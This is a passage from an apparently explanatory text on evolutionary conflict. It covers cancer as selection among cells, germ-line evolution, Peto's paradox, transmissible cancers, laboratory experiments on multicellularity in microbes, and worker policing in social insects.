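In other species, every plant makes pollen and shows no outward sign of conflict. But crosses between two such populations or species sometimes produce male-sterile offspring. These offspring inherit a sterility gene with their mother's mitochondria, but too few of the nuclear genes that suppressed it in her.

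## Cells inside animal bodies, and cancer

Unlike the mitochondria in a cell, which can differ from the moment the cell forms, the cells of a young animal hardly differ at all, because they all carry copies of one fertilized egg's genome. The same genes are therefore passed on whichever cells give rise to the eggs or sperm. Bourke therefore concludes that conflict among cells played no part in the origin of multicellular life. The first multicellular groups formed when daughter cells stayed attached to their parent cell, and they were so small that mutations hardly ever arose as they grew.

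In a larger body, cells divide many times and errors in their DNA accumulate. A mutation in a body cell, called a somatic mutation, can make a liver cell divide too often, but the animal's eggs and sperm do not carry it. For that one gene, the relatedness between the liver cell and the next generation is zero, so harming the body does not reduce the mutation's chance of being inherited. Nearly all the other genes in the cell do have copies in the eggs or sperm, and those copies are not passed on if the animal dies before it breeds. The conflict is between a few mutated genes and the rest of the genome, as it is with a meiotic driver.

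Most somatic mutations cause no such conflict. Michod sorts them by their effects on the cell and on the body. Selection among cells removes mutations that harm both, which is good for the body. The dangerous mutations help a cell multiply but harm the body.

### How a tumour evolves

The cells of a body vary, divide at different rates and pass their mutations on to daughter cells, so they meet Lewontin's three conditions for selection. *Cancer Prevalence Across Vertebrates* (Compton, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes a healthy body as a cooperative system in which cells limit their own division, share resources and die in a controlled way. Cancer cells stop cooperating in these ways and can outcompete the cells that still do.

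A single mutation is rarely enough to cause cancer. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type in an animal* summarizes the standard models, in which a cancer develops once a stem cell (a cell that renews a tissue) has a certain number of driver mutations, which promote tumour growth. Suppose two are needed and each arises once in a million cell divisions. The chance that both arise in the same division is one in a trillion. But if a cell with the first mutation outgrows its neighbours and leaves a million descendants, on average one of them will gain the second mutation the next time they all divide. That cell then starts a faster-growing clone inside the first.

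Further mutations may let the cells invade neighbouring tissue, and some cells travel through the blood and start new tumours elsewhere. Many clones never get this far. *Somatic mutation rates scale with lifespan across mammals* (Cagan, Baez-Ortega and colleagues, 2022) reports that cells with driver mutations take over patches of some healthy tissues as people age.

A tumour dies with its host, if not before, and whatever its cells gained by mutation is lost. Tumours in the next animal have to start again from normal cells. The body's defences against cancer, however, can improve over many generations, because the genes for them are passed on in eggs and sperm.

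### Starting from a single cell

The simplest safeguard is the bottleneck, in which a body starts from a single cell. Such a body cannot inherit a mixture of normal and mutant cells, the way a body that starts from many cells can.

Suppose 90 per cent of the cells available to found new bodies are cooperators and 10 per cent are mutants that do not cooperate. Each body starts from *n* cells drawn at random. As in the two groups of ten, a cell's fitness is 2, plus 4 times the share of cooperators in its body, minus 1 if the cell itself cooperates. On average, 1/*n* of the variation lies between bodies and the rest lies within them.

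| Founding cells | Bodies that contain both kinds | Variation between bodies | Variation within bodies | Cooperators in the next generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 95.7% |
| 2 | 18% | 50% | 50% | 91.9% |
| 4 | 34% | 25% | 75% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 90% | 88.9% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 1% | 99% | 88.2% |

With one founder, each body contains only mutants or only cooperators, so mutants have a fitness of 2 and cooperators 5. With 100 founders, nearly every body is about nine-tenths cooperators, so mutants have a fitness of about 5.6 and cooperators about 4.6. With these numbers, the two types have equal fitness at four founders, and a larger benefit from cooperation would raise that threshold. Biologists have also tested the effect of founder number directly in laboratory populations of microbes.

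New mutations still arise as the body grows, but a bottleneck prevents the resulting mixture of cells from passing to the next generation. If a tenth of an animal's eggs carry a new harmful mutation, about a tenth of its offspring will have the mutation in every cell and the rest will not have it. Selection among the offspring can then remove the mutation.

### Setting aside a germ line

Many animals also separate the germ line from the rest of the body early in development. The roundworm *C. elegans* does this after only four cell divisions, and if the germ-line cells are removed, the worm develops normally but produces no eggs or sperm. *Conflict-reducing innovations in development enable increased multicellular complexity* explains how an early split limits conflict. A mutation that arises in a skin cell after the split dies with the animal. If skin cells could still turn into eggs, a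 mutant line could gain by producing more eggs and doing less of the body's work. Something like this happens in colonial sea squirts (ascidians), where colonies sometimes fuse and some cell lines then produce only germ cells.

Michod modelled how a germ line could evolve in groups of cells that lack one. In the model, cells cooperate until a mutation makes them stop and divide faster. A second gene can give the group a germ line that spends less time dividing than the other cells. In one run, 0.3 per cent of divisions produced a non-cooperating mutant, mutants divided 10 per cent faster, and the germ line divided for 5 units of time instead of 40. If each unit is roughly one division, about 11 per cent of cell lines would mutate in 40 units, compared with 1.5 per cent in 5. The mutants' faster division would widen this gap.

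In the model, the germ-line gene spread because groups that had it passed on more cooperators, so the gene was usually inherited along with cooperation. The share of cooperators rose from almost zero to more than 90 per cent. The heritability of group fitness, or how closely new groups resemble their parent groups in fitness, rose from about 0.6 to nearly 1. The germ line therefore helped to give groups the heredity that selection among them requires.

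Leo Buss also explained the germ line as a way to suppress conflict, and this has been the leading view since the 1980s. *Selection for Mitochondrial Quality Drives Evolution of the Germline* rejects it, because plants and many animals that stay in one place have lasted without an early germ line. It proposes that the mitochondrial mutation rate determines whether an early germ line is favoured. When a cell divides, each daughter receives a random sample of its mitochondria, so after many divisions some cells have far fewer defective ones than others. If copying errors are rare, making eggs late, after more divisions, gives selection more variation to act on, and mitochondrial quality improves over generations. If errors are common, the extra divisions do more harm than good, which favours an early germ line.

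Nuclear mutations could have a similar effect. Most new mutations are harmful, and *Do plants have a segregated germline?* argues that setting the germ line aside early should reduce the number that offspring inherit. Germ-line cells can then divide less often and avoid the DNA damage that body cells suffer as a by-product of their work. This explanation does not require competition among cells.

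Another explanation is division of labour. *Multicellularity in animals* gives the example of volvocine algae, whose cells cannot swim and reproduce at the same time for long. In *Gonium*, every cell must alternate between the two, which limits the size of the group. In *Volvox*, some cells swim and others reproduce, so the group can do both at once and grow larger. Division of labour explains why the two kinds of cell exist, but not why animals separate them so early. One suggestion is that body cells can specialize more freely if they need not keep the ability to become eggs or sperm.

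More than one of these explanations may be right, because a germ line that divides less often collects fewer mutations of every kind, including selfish ones. The case for conflict would be stronger if biologists knew how often selfish mutants reach the eggs or sperm of ordinary animals. The sea squirts show that a cell line can exploit a shared body in this way, but those cases involve fusion between colonies, not a new mutant in a single body.

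Bourke describes another hypothesis, by Reeve and Jeanne, in which slight genetic differences among cells favour a germ line. Suppose that two lines of body cells have each gained 10 mutations since the fertilized egg, and a third line has gained 2. The body lines differ from each other by 20 mutations but from the third line by only 12, so each is more closely related to the third line's offspring than to the other body line's. Reeve and Jeanne call the third line a "virtual dominant" because it can keep a monopoly on reproduction without force. They propose that as bodies gained more cells, these differences in relatedness favoured an early germ line with a low mutation rate. The differences would be very small, so the effect may be weak.

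### Stopping mutant cells

A germ line protects the next generation, but a tumour can still kill the animal. Other safeguards act on the mutant cells themselves.

One defence against cancer is a limit on how many times a cell can divide. The ends of chromosomes shorten each time a cell divides unless an enzyme called telomerase rebuilds them, and a cell stops dividing when they become too short. *Towards a more robust comparative oncology* (Dujon, Biro and colleagues, 2025) reports that rodents heavier than 10 kilograms suppress telomerase in their body cells. A line of mutant cells in such an animal will stop growing unless it gains another mutation that gets around the limit. In naked mole-rats, cells are unusually quick to stop dividing when they touch their neighbours.

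Cells with badly damaged DNA can also kill themselves. The other cells of the body carry the same genes, so one cell's death does those genes almost no harm and may save the animal. The gene *TP53* helps trigger this response, and elephants have about 20 copies of it. It is less clear that stronger responses to DNA damage explain why some species have less cancer than others. Compton and colleagues exposed cells from 15 species to radiation and a chemotherapy drug. Species whose cells responded more strongly tended to have fewer tumours, but the trend was not statistically significant.

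The immune system can destroy mutant cells that neither stop dividing nor kill themselves. Most cells display fragments of their proteins on surface molecules called MHC class I, and immune cells attack cells with unfamiliar fragments, which may come from mutated genes. This safeguard is the most like policing, because some cells act against others. Bats have strong immune systems but only limited defences within their cells, according to *Peto’s paradox’s relevance is off the scale* (Simons, 2025).

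### Body size and cancer risk

Large, long-lived animals do not get far more cancer than small, short-lived ones, although they should if every cell carried the same risk. Humans have about 1,000 times as many cells as mice and live about 30 times as long, so on that simple assumption they should have 30,000 times the risk. Richard Peto pointed out this discrepancy in 1977, and it is known as Peto's paradox. Within a species, however, size raises the risk. *A Test of the Adaptive Lag Hypothesis* reports that larger dog breeds die of cancer more often and that taller people have higher rates of it.

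Until recently, comparisons among species included too few animals to show whether body size affected cancer risk. *Cancer Prevalence across Vertebrates* (2025), the published version of Compton and colleagues' study, used 16,049 post-mortem records from 292 species, mostly in zoos. Larger species had more cancer, but only after the researchers controlled for gestation time, because species with long pregnancies had less. The effect was small. In the 2023 version, a tenfold increase in body mass added 0.68 percentage points to the share of animals with cancer at death, so a species 1,000 times heavier would have about 2 points more.

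Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025) analysed 263 species in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* and also found more cancer in larger ones. They concluded that the paradox is false. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025) replied in *Paradoxical indeed* that Peto's puzzle was why cancer increases so little with size, not whether it increases at all. Simons makes the same point. The paradox stands on Peto's own terms, because the increase is far smaller than would be expected from the number of cells.

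Even the small increase is uncertain. When Dujon and colleagues reanalysed seven datasets, heavier mammals had more cancer but were less likely to die of it, and both estimates had wide margins of error. Many species have only a few dozen records, and with fewer than 25, it is hard to tell a cancer rate of 10 per cent from zero. Zoo animals may also differ from wild ones.

Large animals probably have better defences. Butler and colleagues found that birds and mammals whose ancestors had changed size quickly have less cancer than expected for their size. They estimate that an Asian elephant has the same cancer risk as an animal a tenth of its size. Compton and colleagues reply that this measure of size change does not distinguish lineages that grew from lineages that shrank.

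Cagan and colleagues looked for one possible defence, a lower mutation rate. They sequenced DNA from 208 intestinal crypts from 56 animals of 16 mammal species. Crypts are tiny pits in the gut lining, and the cells in each one descend from a single stem cell. Mice gained 796 single-letter mutations per genome each year, and humans gained 47. The total by the end of life varied only about 3-fold among species, although lifespans varied about 30-fold and body masses about 40,000-fold.

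The mutation rate was closely related to lifespan but not to body mass in the same way. Slower mutation could therefore help explain why long-lived animals do not get much more cancer, but a large animal still has many more cells in which a tumour could start. Other tissues may not follow this pattern. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* describes a study of blood stem cells in which humans had many more mutations at the end of life than mice did.

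### Cancers that outlive their hosts

Most cancers die with their host, but a few have spread to new animals as living cells. The cells must reach another body and then survive its immune system. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes these cancers as new evolving populations that arose from within an organism. This is close to a major transition in reverse, because part of a body becomes a lineage that reproduces separately, although it still needs hosts, as any parasite does. Biologists often compare cancer to a line of Cape honeybee workers that lives as a parasite in other colonies.

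Unlike an ordinary tumour, a transmissible one can carry its adaptations from host to host. The oldest known example is a venereal tumour of dogs, which spreads during mating. It began in a single dog, about 11,000 years ago according to *Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer*, or 4,000 to 8,500 years ago according to *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea*. The tumour usually shrinks after three to nine months and rarely kills. At least five times, these tumours have taken up mitochondria from their hosts, and selection has since removed harmful mutations from the acquired mitochondrial genomes.

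Tasmanian devils have two transmissible cancers, both spread by biting. The first began in a female in the 1980s or early 1990s, and the second in a male around 2010. The first avoids immune attack partly by producing less MHC class I, but the second still produces it, so how it escapes is less clear. *The devil in more detail* (Storfer, Beer and colleagues, 2025) reports that infected populations have fallen by an average of 77 per cent.

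Early models predicted that the first cancer would drive devils to extinction, but Storfer and colleagues now think this unlikely. The disease develops slowly enough that infected females can often breed again. Each case led to about 3.5 new ones at the disease's peak, and now leads to about 1. Some tumours have also shrunk without treatment, and genetic changes in both devils and tumours may contribute to this. In a model based on nearly two decades of field data, devils survived for 50 generations in 77 per cent of simulations.

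Clams, mussels and other bivalves have at least ten transmissible cancers, whose cells can survive for weeks in seawater. One that began in a mussel species has spread to two other mussel species, in South America and Europe. Another, in soft-shell clams, is more than 200 years old. It was known only from the Atlantic coast of North America until Weinandt, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Atlantic to Pacific*, found it in Puget Sound, on the Pacific coast. At one site there, 27 of 60 clams sampled in 2022 had the disease, as did 22 of 27 sampled in 2024. Genetic markers showed that the cancer had come from the Atlantic coast, where only about 1 to 5 per cent of clams now have it. The disease does not progress in about half of the infected Atlantic clams, which suggests that clams there have evolved some protection.

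## Microbes made to evolve as groups in the laboratory

Nearly all animals start from one cell, and most have other defences against selfish cell lines, so it is hard to use animals to study what happens without these safeguards. Some microbes also form groups, and they reproduce fast enough for biologists to change one condition, such as how closely group members are related, and follow the effects for hundreds of generations. Several of these experiments count cheats, which are cells that contribute less than their share to something the group needs, yet leave more offspring than their neighbours. Obligate cheats depend on cooperators, because a group of only obligate cheats fails. Facultative cheats cooperate normally when they are among their own kind.

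### Amoebae that lose the ability to build a stalk

The slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives in soil as single amoebae that eat bacteria. When food runs out, about 10,000 of them gather into a slug a few millimetres long, which crawls towards heat and light. About a fifth of the cells then die to form a stalk, and the rest climb it and become spores. If two strains share a slug, one can cheat by putting fewer of its cells into the stalk. For example, a mutation might make cells less sticky, so that they slip to the back of the slug, where the spores form, though cells that aren't sticky enough fall off.

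In *High relatedness is necessary and sufficient* (2011), Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues started 24 lines from a single clone and ran them for 31 rounds, or about 290 cell generations. In each round, they spread about a million well-mixed spores on a plate, let the amoebae feed and multiply, and collected spores from the fruiting bodies. Although the lines began as clones, the mixing scattered any new mutant's descendants among cells without the mutation, so relatedness at that gene was close to zero.

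By the end, 19 of the 24 lines cheated their ancestor when the researchers mixed the two. On average, 31 per cent of the clones in a line could not form a fruiting body by themselves, and in one line 69 per cent could not. The more of these clones a mixture contained, the fewer spores it produced.

Walker, Sherpa and colleagues (2023), in *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*, later sequenced the DNA of all 24 lines. In 14 of them, they found mutations in the same gene, which encodes a receptor on the cell surface. The ancestor had none of these mutations, and they are unlikely to have arisen in the same gene so often by chance. Losing the receptor was therefore probably an advantage.

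Losing the ability to fruit might have been an advantage for some reason other than cheating, such as better feeding by single amoebae. To check, Walker and colleagues examined lines from another experiment, in which biologists had moved well-mixed amoebae to fresh plates every 48 hours, before they could gather. None of about 2,000 clones had lost the ability to fruit, and only about 3 per cent formed misshapen fruiting bodies. These lines came from different strains, so they are not a perfect control. Still, the large difference suggests that non-fruiting mutants spread in the 2011 experiment because they gained something during the group stage.

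Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues also estimated how often such mutants arise. They kept 90 more lines and repeatedly restarted each from one randomly picked amoeba, so selection could remove only the most harmful mutations. Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* (2011) reports that after almost 1,000 generations, every line could still fruit. Since no line lost this ability in a combined total of about 90,000 generations, the true rate is very probably below 1 in 30,000 per generation. From a limit like this, the researchers calculated that obligate cheats would not take over even if a single amoeba grew into a colony with as many cells as a blue whale, as long as the next colony again started from one cell.

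That calculation covers only mutations that abolish fruiting, and a whale's cells can malfunction in many other ways. But it fits observations in nature, where the amoebae in a fruiting body are usually close relatives. The researchers had found no obligate cheats among more than 2,000 wild clones.

Other experiments with the same species gave more complicated results. Inglis, Ryu and colleagues (2017), in *Does High Relatedness Promote Cheater‐Free Multicellularity in Synthetic Lifecycles?*, changed how clones grew and dispersed. High relatedness kept cheating mutants from spreading. They spread at low relatedness, but increased most at an intermediate level. Spatially structured growth, one of the methods used to raise relatedness, also favoured mutants that cheated by growing faster. Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010), in *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low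 relatedness*, mixed eight wild strains and followed them for ten rounds of fruiting. One strain took over all twelve populations at high relatedness, while three strains predominated in all twelve at low relatedness. As the title indicates, cheating did not explain the difference, so changing relatedness can affect which strains win for other reasons.

### A fungus with and without fusion

The 2011 experiment had no matching set of lines that evolved at high relatedness. Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016) made that comparison with the mould *Neurospora crassa* in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*. The mould's colonies grow as branching threads that fuse where they meet, and nuclei can move through parts of the shared network, so conflict may arise between nuclei. A nucleus cheats if it gets into more spores while doing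 less for the growth of the network.

The researchers kept eight lines of an ordinary strain and eight of a mutant strain whose threads cannot fuse. Twice a week, they moved 1 per cent of the spores to a fresh tube, where the spores were packed so densely that the young colonies touched. The ordinary colonies merged into one, while each mutant spore grew into a separate colony that made its own spores and whose nuclei were all alike except for new mutations. After 31 transfers, or about 205 generations, the researchers counted the spores.

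| | Colonies fuse | Colonies stay separate |
|---|---|---|
| Spore yield | fell to about a third on average, and fell in every line | no significant change |
| Lines with low-yield types | 8 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Share of low-yield types in those lines | 15 to 87% | 4 to 48% |

Low yield alone does not make a type a cheat, so Bastiaans and colleagues tested types from the fusing lines against their ancestor, starting with one evolved spore for every nine ancestral ones. Most of the low-yield types increased their share, mainly because the ancestor produced fewer spores when mixed with them, and much less because they produced more themselves. The loss to the colony was therefore larger than the cheats' gain. When the researchers crossed cheats with the ancestor, half of the offspring cheated, as expected if a single mutation were responsible.

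Two cheats had no significant advantage over a strain they could not fuse with. Their growth alone would predict a large disadvantage, since one made about 64 times fewer spores than the ancestor and the other about 7 times fewer, but they did not have one. Bastiaans and colleagues suggest that cheats can also live on enzymes that neighbours release, or on the contents of cells that die when incompatible threads meet.

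This may explain why low-yield types turned up in three of the lines that could not fuse. Their share rose in all three over ten more transfers, from 4, 12 and 48 per cent to 10, 28 and 53 per cent. The researchers did not test whether these types gain in competition, so it is uncertain whether they are cheats. If they are, preventing fusion does not stop cheats from exploiting what the bodies share outside their walls.

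Cooperators usually survived alongside cheats. Seven of the eight fusing lines still contained both after 41 transfers. In one line that the researchers studied closely, cheats did better than cooperators when rare but worse when common. In another line, cheats had the advantage at every frequency tested, and the cooperators disappeared.

### Yeast clusters that grow by staying together

*Dictyostelium* and *Neurospora* can form mixed groups because separate cells or colonies join. Snowflake yeast instead forms groups when daughter cells stay attached to their mothers after division. William Ratcliff and colleagues first described it in 2012. Each day, they let ten populations of ordinary baker's yeast settle briefly, then moved only the cells at the bottom to fresh broth. Clusters sink faster than single cells, and within 60 days branching clusters predominated in all ten populations. Losing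 the function of one gene, *ACE2*, is enough to keep the cells attached.

A snowflake cluster reproduces when a link between two cells snaps and a branch falls off. All the cells in the branch descend from the cell at its base. If a mutation arises, the mutant's descendants therefore sit together at the end of one branch. A break at the mutant cell or beyond it produces an entirely mutant cluster, while one closer to the centre produces a mixed cluster, but later breaks separate the two kinds. Clusters thus pass through a genetic bottleneck without breaking up into single cells, and mutants soon have to succeed or fail as clusters of their own.

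Ratcliff's group has continued the daily selection for years. In 2023 it reported that after 600 transfers, clusters in lines that could not use oxygen had become about 20,000 times larger and were visible to the naked eye. Their cells had grown longer, which reduced crowding, and their branches had become entangled, so a single broken link no longer split the cluster. The clusters still developed as clones. In 2025 the group reported that the yeast had doubled its whole genome within the first 50 days and kept the extra copies for more than 1,000 days. Doubling made the cells bigger and longer, and the clusters larger.

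Predators can also favour cells that stay together. *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation* describes green algae that lived with a predator for 50 weeks, or about 750 generations. Simple multicellular clusters evolved in two of the five populations with predators and in none without them. The algae still formed clusters after four years without predators.

In both cases, a group starts with almost no conflict as a by-product of how its cells divide. This supports Bourke's argument that conflict among cells played no part in the origin of multicellular life. It does not show that complex bodies need no other safeguards, because even the largest yeast clusters are tiny compared with most animals.

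### Bacterial mats that reproduce through their cheats

Paul Rainey's group studies a case in which staying together leads quickly to conflict. When the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* grows in an unshaken tube of broth, it uses up the oxygen everywhere except near the surface. Mutants called wrinkly spreaders make excess cellulose, which holds their cells together in a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Making cellulose slows a cell's growth, and further mutations often switch its production off. The resulting smooth cells get oxygen without helping to support the mat, and they multiply until it collapses.

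Smooth cells can also swim, so they could found new mats. *Evolutionary dynamics of nascent multicellular lineages* (Doulcier, Remigi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a pond full of reeds, each supporting one mat. When a mat sinks, smooth cells from another mat can settle on the free reed. If some of their descendants regain the ability to make cellulose, a new mat forms. A mat that never produced smooth cells would leave no offspring, however long it lasted. Rainey therefore compares the smooth cells to a germ line, although they begin as cheats.

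The group turned this into an experiment in which glass tubes replace the reeds:

1. A single type of wrinkly cell founds a mat, which has six days to grow. The line dies out if the mat collapses early or contains no smooth cells at the end.
2. The researchers move smooth cells to a fresh tube for three days. The line dies out if no wrinkly cells appear.
3. One type of wrinkly cell from this tube founds the next mat.
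4. When a line dies out, a survivor chosen at random from the same rack of eight takes its place.

Unlike a breeder, the researchers do not pick the best mats. Any line that completes the cycle goes on.

Katrin Hammerschmidt and colleagues first ran this life cycle for ten rounds in a study published in 2014. Each switch between wrinkly and smooth needs a new mutation, so most lines depended on luck. One line replaced all the others because it switched more reliably. It had a mutation that disabled *mutS*, a gene that helps repair DNA, and made copying errors more common, especially where the DNA letter G occurs several times in a row. A gene that controls cellulose production contains a run of seven Gs. Adding or losing one G turned the gene off, and another error could turn it back on.

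Poor DNA repair normally harms a cell's descendants. Here it spread because lines that could switch outlasted lines that could not.

Doulcier and colleagues then took the winning line and made a second version with *mutS* repaired. They ran both versions for ten more rounds in tubes 17 millimetres wide, the usual size, and 35 millimetres wide, with 48 lines in each of the four groups. Wide tubes need stronger mats, and in the first round mats collapsed in 40 of 96 wide tubes but only 3 of 96 standard ones.

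Nearly all the lines with the repaired gene failed in the wide tubes. But in the second round, one of them acquired a mutation in *mutL*, another DNA-repair gene, and switching became reliable again. Every line that survived to the end descended from that line. Without the mutation, all of them would have died out by the third round. Reversing this mutation alone removed most of the improvement.

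The lines that kept the original switch did best in standard tubes, where half of the founding lines lasted all ten rounds. But their performance declined after the third round, as mats became less durable and switching less reliable. Doulcier and colleagues think this probably happened because few lines died. With few deaths, there was little selection between lines, while selection continued among the cells inside them. If this is right, traits that keep groups alive can decay because few groups die.

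Luck also made some lines look better adapted than they were. One line without the switch, grown in standard tubes, outlived the seven others in its rack in the fifth round and filled all eight places. By the end it had 11 descendants, but the researchers found no good evidence that it had improved.

### How patches can make groups compete

Selection can act on groups only if they meet Lewontin's three conditions of variation, reproduction and heredity. A germ line helps with heredity, but it evolves through selection among groups. Clarke (2014), in *Origins of evolutionary transitions*, calls this a chicken-and-egg problem. In 2020, Andrew Black, Pierrick Bourrat and Rainey proposed that the environment can supply all three conditions at first, which they called ecological scaffolding. Separate patches of food keep groups apart, so the groups can differ. Groups reproduce when their cells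 disperse and found new groups in other patches. If only one or a few cells found each patch, the new group resembles its parent.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can reverse the direction of selection. Suppose each patch has food for about a million cells. A fast strain doubles every day and a slow strain every day and a half. Once the food runs out, the number of living cells halves each day.

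| Cells alive in a patch | Fast strain | Slow strain |
|---|---|---|
| Day 20, one founder of one strain | 1,048,576 | about 10,300 |
| Day 30, one founder of one strain | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Day 30, one founder of each strain | about 1,000 | about 10 |

If cells disperse to new patches every 20 days, the fast strain wins. If they disperse every 30 days, a patch with only slow cells sends out about 1,000 times as many cells as a patch with only fast ones, because the fast cells use up their food too early. Slow growth then looks like restraint for the good of the group, although the cells have not evolved a way to cooperate. The slow strain's advantage depends on the cells living in separate patches, each with one founder, because when both strains share a patch, the slow one loses by about 100 to 1.

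In the model by Black and colleagues, cells first evolve slower growth in this way. Rarer mutations can then produce helper cells, which do not disperse but help others in the patch to do so. In one version, 100 helpers double the number of founders that leave a patch. With helpers, a patch can spread well without slowing its growth as much. The result is a simple division of labour between cells that reproduce and cells that do not. It evolves only because the patches were already making groups compete.

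The scaffold has to keep groups separate through the whole life cycle, including dispersal. *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity* (Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues, 2020) compared *Pseudomonas* lines that never mixed with lines whose cells mixed and competed while dispersing. Mixing favoured faster cell growth at the expense of traits that helped the groups, even though the mats were still separate. The 2025 experiment kept lines apart throughout, so its scaffold was the stronger kind.

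In the laboratory, researchers supply the tubes, set the timetable and replace lines that die out. The experiments show that groups can evolve new adaptations under such conditions, but not how often these conditions last long enough in ponds or soils. Researchers have also not yet shown that a *Pseudomonas* line could maintain its life cycle without their help.

### The dispute over fitness decoupling

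In the later part of a transition, group fitness is no longer the average fitness of the cells, and it can rise while cell fitness falls. Michod calls this a decoupling of fitness. Some biologists also say that fitness moves from cells to the group, or that cells "export" it.

The 2014 *Pseudomonas* experiment seemed to show this happening. After ten rounds, 14 evolved lines were more likely than 15 ancestral lines to persist through a full life cycle in competition with a reference strain, but their mats contained fewer cells.

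Hammerschmidt, Rose and Rainey now reject that reading of their own data. In *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* (2022), written with Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues, they point out that the two measurements covered different periods. Persistence covered a whole round of the life cycle, while the cell counts covered only growth within it. The table of fast and slow strains shows how this can mislead. Someone who counted cells on day 20 and new groups on day 30 would conclude that the slow strain had fitter groups but less fit cells, even though on day 30 it has both more cells and more new groups than the fast strain.

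Bourrat and colleagues also prove that the two kinds of fitness are equal if both are measured as long-term growth rates over the same events. Sort groups by size, and let *c*ᵢ be the number of groups in size class *i* and *k*ᵢ the number of cells in each. The total number of cells is then

*n* = Σ *k*ᵢ*c*ᵢ

Once the proportions of groups of different sizes stop changing, the number of groups of each size multiplies by the same factor, λ, in each time step. The total number of cells therefore multiplies by λ too. For example, 100 groups of 10 cells and 50 groups of 40 contain 3,000 cells. If the number of groups of each size grows by a tenth, there are 110 and 55 groups, containing 3,300 cells, which is also an increase of a tenth. The only exception is a population whose groups can keep growing without limit, so that the proportions never stop changing.

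This result does not rule out conflict, because the proof concerns cells that all have the same genes and the model leaves out cheats. Smooth cells do outgrow wrinkly ones inside a mat, and counting cells there is the right way to predict which kind will take over the mat. But that count does not measure the cells' fitness over the whole life cycle.

Shelton and Michod avoid the mistake by defining decoupling in terms of a cell's counterfactual fitness outside the group, which can fall while group fitness rises. Bourrat and colleagues accept the measurement as useful but deny that anything passes from the cell to the group. In their example, round yeast cells do best alone, while long cells do best in a snowflake cluster because more of them fit. As clusters evolve longer cells, the cells become less fit alone. But selection in the clusters would have favoured long cells even if they had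 also done better alone, so the lower counterfactual fitness is a side effect of adapting to life in a group.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about words, since both sides accept that cells can become worse at living alone as their groups improve. But this need not happen if there is no trade-off between living alone and living in a group. Bourrat and colleagues therefore propose a different sign of a transition, a group's escape from a trade-off that limited its single-celled ancestors.

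In cyanobacteria, for example, photosynthesis releases oxygen, which damages the enzyme that the bacteria use to capture nitrogen from the air. Some single-celled species solve this problem by photosynthesizing during the day and capturing nitrogen at night. In the filaments of *Anabaena*, specialized cells capture nitrogen while their neighbours photosynthesize, and the cells exchange the products, so the filament can do both jobs well at once.

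In the 2014 *Pseudomonas* experiment, most evolved lines persisted better but had fewer cells, while two persisted better without this reduction. Bourrat and colleagues regard these two as the most likely signs of a transition under way, and suggest that a higher mutation rate may have helped them acquire the rarer mutations required. The 2025 experiment produced another possible sign of a transition. Among lines in wide tubes that began without the switch, survival in the mat phase did not trade off against survival in the smooth phase. Doulcier and colleagues think these lines' mutations may have broken the link between survival in the two phases.

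## Workers inside insect colonies

The cells of a yeast cluster or an animal start out as clones, but the members of an insect colony are a family, each with a different mixture of its parents' genes, so there is potential for conflict from the beginning. In ants, bees and wasps, much of this conflict is over who produces the males. Most workers in these species cannot mate, but many have working ovaries, and their unfertilized eggs can develop into males.

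### How closely a worker is related to the males

*Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) explains that in ants, bees and wasps, fertilized eggs develop into females and unfertilized eggs into males. Biologists call this haplodiploidy, because males are haploid (one set of chromosomes) and females are diploid (two sets). A male has only one set to pass on, so all his sperm are identical. Full sisters therefore share all the genes they got from their father and, on average, half of those they got from their mother, so their relatedness is 3/4. Half-sisters with different fathers have a relatedness of only 1/4.

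To work out a worker's relatedness to a male, pick one of her genes at random and find the chance that he inherited a copy of it:

- Her own son receives half of her genes, so the chance is 0.5.
- For a son of the queen, who is the worker's brother, the chance is 0.25. The gene came from the queen with a chance of one half, and if it did, the queen passed the same copy to her son with a chance of one half.
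- For another worker's son, the chance is half of the relatedness between the two workers, which is 0.375 if they are full sisters and 0.125 if they are half-sisters.

If the queen has mated with *k* males who father equal numbers of workers, about 1/*k* of a worker's sisters are full sisters. Her average relatedness to other workers' sons is then

0.375/*k* + 0.125(1 − 1/*k*) = 0.125 + 0.25/*k*

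| Queen's mates | Own sons | Queen's sons | Other workers' sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.208 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.138 |

A worker's genes gain when a sister's son replaces one of the queen's sons if the queen has mated with one male, but lose if she has mated with more than two. A worker is always most closely related to her own sons, so in a colony with many fathers her genes would gain most if she laid eggs and stopped every other worker from doing so. When all the workers police each other, hardly any of them can have sons.

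### What happens to workers' eggs

Ratnieks and Visscher looked for policing in honeybees because honeybee queens mate with 10 to 20 males (*Worker policing in the honeybee*, 1989). They put eggs laid by workers and by queens into colonies that had a queen, and checked which eggs remained a day later. Only 9 of 1,340 worker-laid eggs (0.7 per cent) remained, compared with 661 of 1,461 queen-laid eggs (45 per cent), according to Wenseleers and Ratnieks (*Enforced altruism in insect societies*, 2006).

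Policing would be wasteful if workers regularly removed half the queen's eggs, but experimenters had moved the eggs with forceps, mostly into unrelated colonies. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* reports that, over two days of the three-day egg stage, workers removed 9.6 per cent of unmoved queen-laid eggs in cells for males and 4.1 per cent of those in cells for workers. The queen soon laid new eggs in most of the emptied cells.

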